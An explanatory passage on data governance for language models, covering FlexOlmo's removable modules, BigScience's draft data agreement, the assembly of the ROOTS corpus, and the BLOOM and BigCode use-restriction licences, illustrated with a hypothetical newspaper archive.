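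Another approach is to plan for data removal before training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from separate modules. Each data owner starts with a shared public model, keeps it fixed and trains an additional module on their own data. The owner shares the module but not the text. Developers then combine the modules and can later remove one without retraining the rest. Kyle Lo, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also worked on this system.

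Shi and colleagues tested removal with a module they had trained on news. When they took it out, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Because owners keep their text, the design also reduces the need to police copies, but it doesn't eliminate leaks. In a test on a mathematics dataset, the researchers could extract 0.7% of the sampled documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model that wasn't trained on the dataset.

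This would suit the newspaper if it wanted to withdraw its whole archive. To remove only the woman's passage, it would have to retrain its module without that passage. Shi and colleagues trained each module on 50 billion tokens and the public model on 1 trillion, so retraining one module would take far less computation than starting over, but still a lot for a single request.

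## How the proposal was put into practice

BigScience got as far as drafting a contract between data providers and data hosts. Jernite and colleagues included version 0.1 of this Provider-Host Agreement in the appendix to the 2022 paper. They credit it to legal scholars and other interested members of the data governance group, without naming anyone. Meanwhile, BigScience was collecting text for BLOOM under looser arrangements than the paper proposed.

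### What the agreement required

If the French newspaper and the library signed the agreement, the library could store, process, label and share the listed datasets anywhere in the world, free of charge. The newspaper could still license the same archive to others, but the library could not transfer or sublicense its rights.

The newspaper would guarantee that it owned the articles or had the rights it needed to share them. It would have to warn the library if it learned of a copyright claim or a breach of privacy law, but it would not have to guarantee that the articles were accurate. The library would credit the newspaper, claim no rights over the text and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove personal data from the text before using it. If the library learned of a claim about the data, it would have to stop using the data until the claim was resolved.

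That last duty is the closest the draft comes to a right of contestation. Jernite and colleagues omitted from the template the host's duty to honour legitimate removal requests. The woman who wants her debts removed from the archive is not a party to the contract, so she would have to hope that the library treated her request as a claim, or rely on data protection law.

The newspaper would list its datasets and set conditions in Exhibit A, a form attached to the agreement. It could, for example, require researchers to release their models openly or to put a RAIL licence on them. It would also choose how the library may distribute the archive, which largely determines whether anyone can remove a passage later.

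| Distribution option | What the library may do | Effect of a later removal |
|---|---|---|
| Host only | Use the data itself and publish only descriptions of it, such as word counts | The library deletes its own copy |
| Signed promise | Give the data to users who agree not to pass it on | Users keep the passage until their own contracts make them update |
| Controlled system | Give access through a system with authentication or synchronisation | The library can update synchronised copies |
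| Modified data | Share a changed version, for instance with personal details anonymised | Depends on how the library shares it |
| Public release | Publish the data under a licence such as Creative Commons | Copies that people have downloaded stay in circulation |

Public release suits parliamentary records, which anyone can already copy. Releasing a newspaper archive full of information about private people would defeat the purpose of the governance structure, and the form includes no warning to providers about this.

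### When a provider withdraws

Suppose the newspaper decides on 1 March to withdraw its archive. It has to explain why, give 60 days' notice and offer the library a chance to negotiate new terms. If they don't agree, the contract ends on 30 April. The library then has until 14 May to stop using the archive and any processed versions, after which it must delete them immediately, except for anything the law requires it to keep. If the library breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days, the newspaper can end the contract sooner.

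The Brazilian laboratory has not signed this contract, so what happens to its copy depends on its own agreement with the library. The laboratory could keep using a model it trained in April, because termination does not affect "already completed or created" derived works, but it could not train a new one on the archive in June. The draft is unclear about a model that is half trained when the contract ends.

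This exception has a practical reason. According to *BLOOM*, training took about three and a half months and more than a million compute hours, on a corpus with 498 component datasets. Few laboratories would commit that much time and computing if any one provider could later cancel the result, so the exception places the burden on the provider instead.

### Problems in the draft

Several clauses conflict. The newspaper grants a licence that is "irrevocable, perpetual", yet either side may end the agreement, and a further clause limits its term to the life of the newspaper's intellectual property rights. A court might reconcile these by reading the licence as subject to the termination clause, but a provider that joined because it could leave should not have to depend on a court reading it that way.

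The deletion clause covers both parties, so read literally, it would make the newspaper delete its own archive, which nobody can have intended. The definition of a derived work is also too broad. It includes any artifact created using the data, so the library could argue that its cleaned copy is a derived work that it may keep despite the deletion clause.

The library also promises to cover the newspaper against legal claims arising from the agreed use of the data, and the newspaper promises to cover the library against other people's copyright and privacy claims, provided it has followed the data management plan. If a freelance journalist sued over the use of her articles for research, both promises could apply, and the newspaper and the library could each ask the other to pay.

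The draft also does not specify which country's law applies. It lists a "Governing Law" clause among those that continue after termination, but contains no such clause. Most of the section numbers in that list are one too high. When they are corrected, the number given for "Governing Law" is that of the section on disputes, so the drafters may have replaced the governing-law clause with that section. Under it, disputes go first to a process run by the BigScience community, but according to Akiki and colleagues the project's organised work ended on 27 May 2022, before the paper was published that June.

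A lawyer could correct most of these faults quickly, and they are not surprising in a version 0.1. But the drafters seem to have deliberately chosen the exception for trained models and the option of public release.

### How BigScience assembled ROOTS

Akiki and colleagues explain that BigScience had to do much of its work on governance rules, sourcing and text preparation in parallel, because its time on the supercomputer was fixed and the corpus had to be ready. Ideally, it would have completed these steps in that order.

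ROOTS contains 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and later expanded some of them into language families. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to choosing sources and guiding how engineers processed the text. Participants also catalogued 252 sources and held hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which brings together African NLP researchers.

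The amount of text per language remained very unequal. English makes up 30% of the corpus, while the Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, together account for about 0.4 of its roughly 1,600 gigabytes. Chitumbuka has only 170 kilobytes, less text than most novels.

Participants selected the sources for 62% of the corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of text from the web archive Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for using OSCAR. Earlier models had relied heavily on web crawls, so leaving them out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with those models. BigScience was also about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time.

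The 62% is the share of the corpus that people chose by hand. Choosing sources this way is an improvement on indiscriminate crawling, but it does not mean that the owners agreed to the use of their text. Participants proposed hundreds of websites, and engineers then took the pages from Common Crawl's archive. Much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web-based corpus.

BigScience asked some providers for explicit permission, including AI2 for a collection of scientific papers and the newspaper *Le Monde* for its articles. For crawled text, Laurençon and colleagues concede that it is "next to impossible" to identify individual contributors and ask for their consent.

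### Personal information and access

Engineers wrote rules to remove personal details by recognising patterns such as phone numbers, card numbers, email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses. They applied these rules only to the OSCAR text, which they considered the greatest privacy risk. The rules could not recognise names or descriptions of a person's debts.

Volunteers had built a more ambitious tool, muliwai, to find names in more than 100 languages. It labelled likely names in a sentence, translated the sentence and checked whether the labels still applied. BigScience did not use muliwai on ROOTS because the corpus was large, the tool's effect on the training text was uncertain and the computing deadline was close.

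BigScience kept the corpus's sources separate until the last stages of processing, so that it could trace each one and set terms for it. It then released 223 of the 498 components, after considering their licences, privacy risks and any agreements with the original custodians. Researchers who needed the rest could apply to join the project's own analysis of the data.

This followed the proposal's principle that different data needs different terms. The proposal also called for hosts around the world, close to the communities whose text they held. BigScience instead gathered its datasets on Hugging Face's platform, which was practical but left one company hosting text from dozens of countries.

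The project's papers on BLOOM, ROOTS and the workshop do not name any provider or host that signed the agreement. Providers such as *Le Monde* may have accepted other terms, or signed the template without announcing it. The papers also do not report that anyone founded the DSO, and there is no record that it was founded later.

### The licence for BLOOM

BigScience had more success with the terms for using the finished model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed using licences to make conditions on the use of AI legally enforceable. BLOOM's licence, dated 19 May (BigScience, 2022), lets people use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, subject to 13 restrictions based on the charter and the model card. One restriction forbids using the model to defame or harass others.

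Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a modified version must pass these restrictions on, a requirement much like the flow-down rule for data. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asks who could enforce them. Suppose a company modifies a BigScience model, and someone uses the company's version to harass a stranger online. Mitchell cannot tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company would have to act.

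Mitchell was writing about Open RAIL-M, a later version of the licence for any AI model. However, RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes the two licences as almost the same, and a sentence he criticises appears in both. That sentence obliges developers to "require" their users to comply, but doesn't explain whether this means getting their agreement, warning them or suing them. Mitchell would make developers enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and would let people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves.

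The drafters, who include Nikpoor's co-chair Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, leave enforcement to the model's licensor. They believe the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because the licensor could start at any time. They accept that this may not be enough for openly released models. They also want licensors to be flexible, so that someone whose harmless use falls under a restriction can ask for permission.

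Deterrence is plausible for a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work. But a threat is more credible when it is clear who can carry it out. BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a large group of volunteers with no legal entity, so it is unclear who would decide to sue.

### What later projects kept

The licence spread much further than the data agreement. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted it in 2022, and other companies wrote their own use restrictions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. Licences with use restrictions accounted for 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for conventional open-source licences. The 12.1% includes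 models such as Meta's Llama, whose terms Meta wrote itself, so the figure overstates BigScience's direct influence.

An earlier study they cite found that the share grew from almost nothing to more than 20% in the 18 months after mid-2022. If the two counts are comparable, the share has since fallen, even though more models now carry such licences. Many open-source developers reject use restrictions on principle because they believe people should be free to run software for any purpose.

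McDuff and colleagues also found that tools for checking whether people obey the restrictions are "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program contains a licensed model, but it is much harder to tell what someone is using the model for. They suggested public channels for complaints and hidden marks in a model's output. Two of them, Daniel McDuff and Danish Contractor, helped develop this kind of licence, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

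BigCode, a follow-up project that builds models for writing computer code, kept the restrictions. Its licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, lets people modify its models and share commercial versions without paying royalties, subject to rules against misuse.

BigCode kept the proposal's idea that people could contest the use of their data for training, but did not require agreement in advance. Like the European HPLT project, it collected its data first, in this case openly licensed code. Programmers could then search for their username from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to see whether the dataset contained their work, and could ask BigCode to leave it out of later versions. Shared stewardship has appeared on a smaller scale, as with the British choirs and their data steward, but none of these projects set up an international body like the DSO.

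BigCode's lookup tool gave programmers an easy way to find out whether they are in the data, which BigScience had promised in an early draft of its values. The tool works because code on GitHub is stored under its owner's username. The woman in the newspaper article has no username to search for, and she may share her name with many other people.
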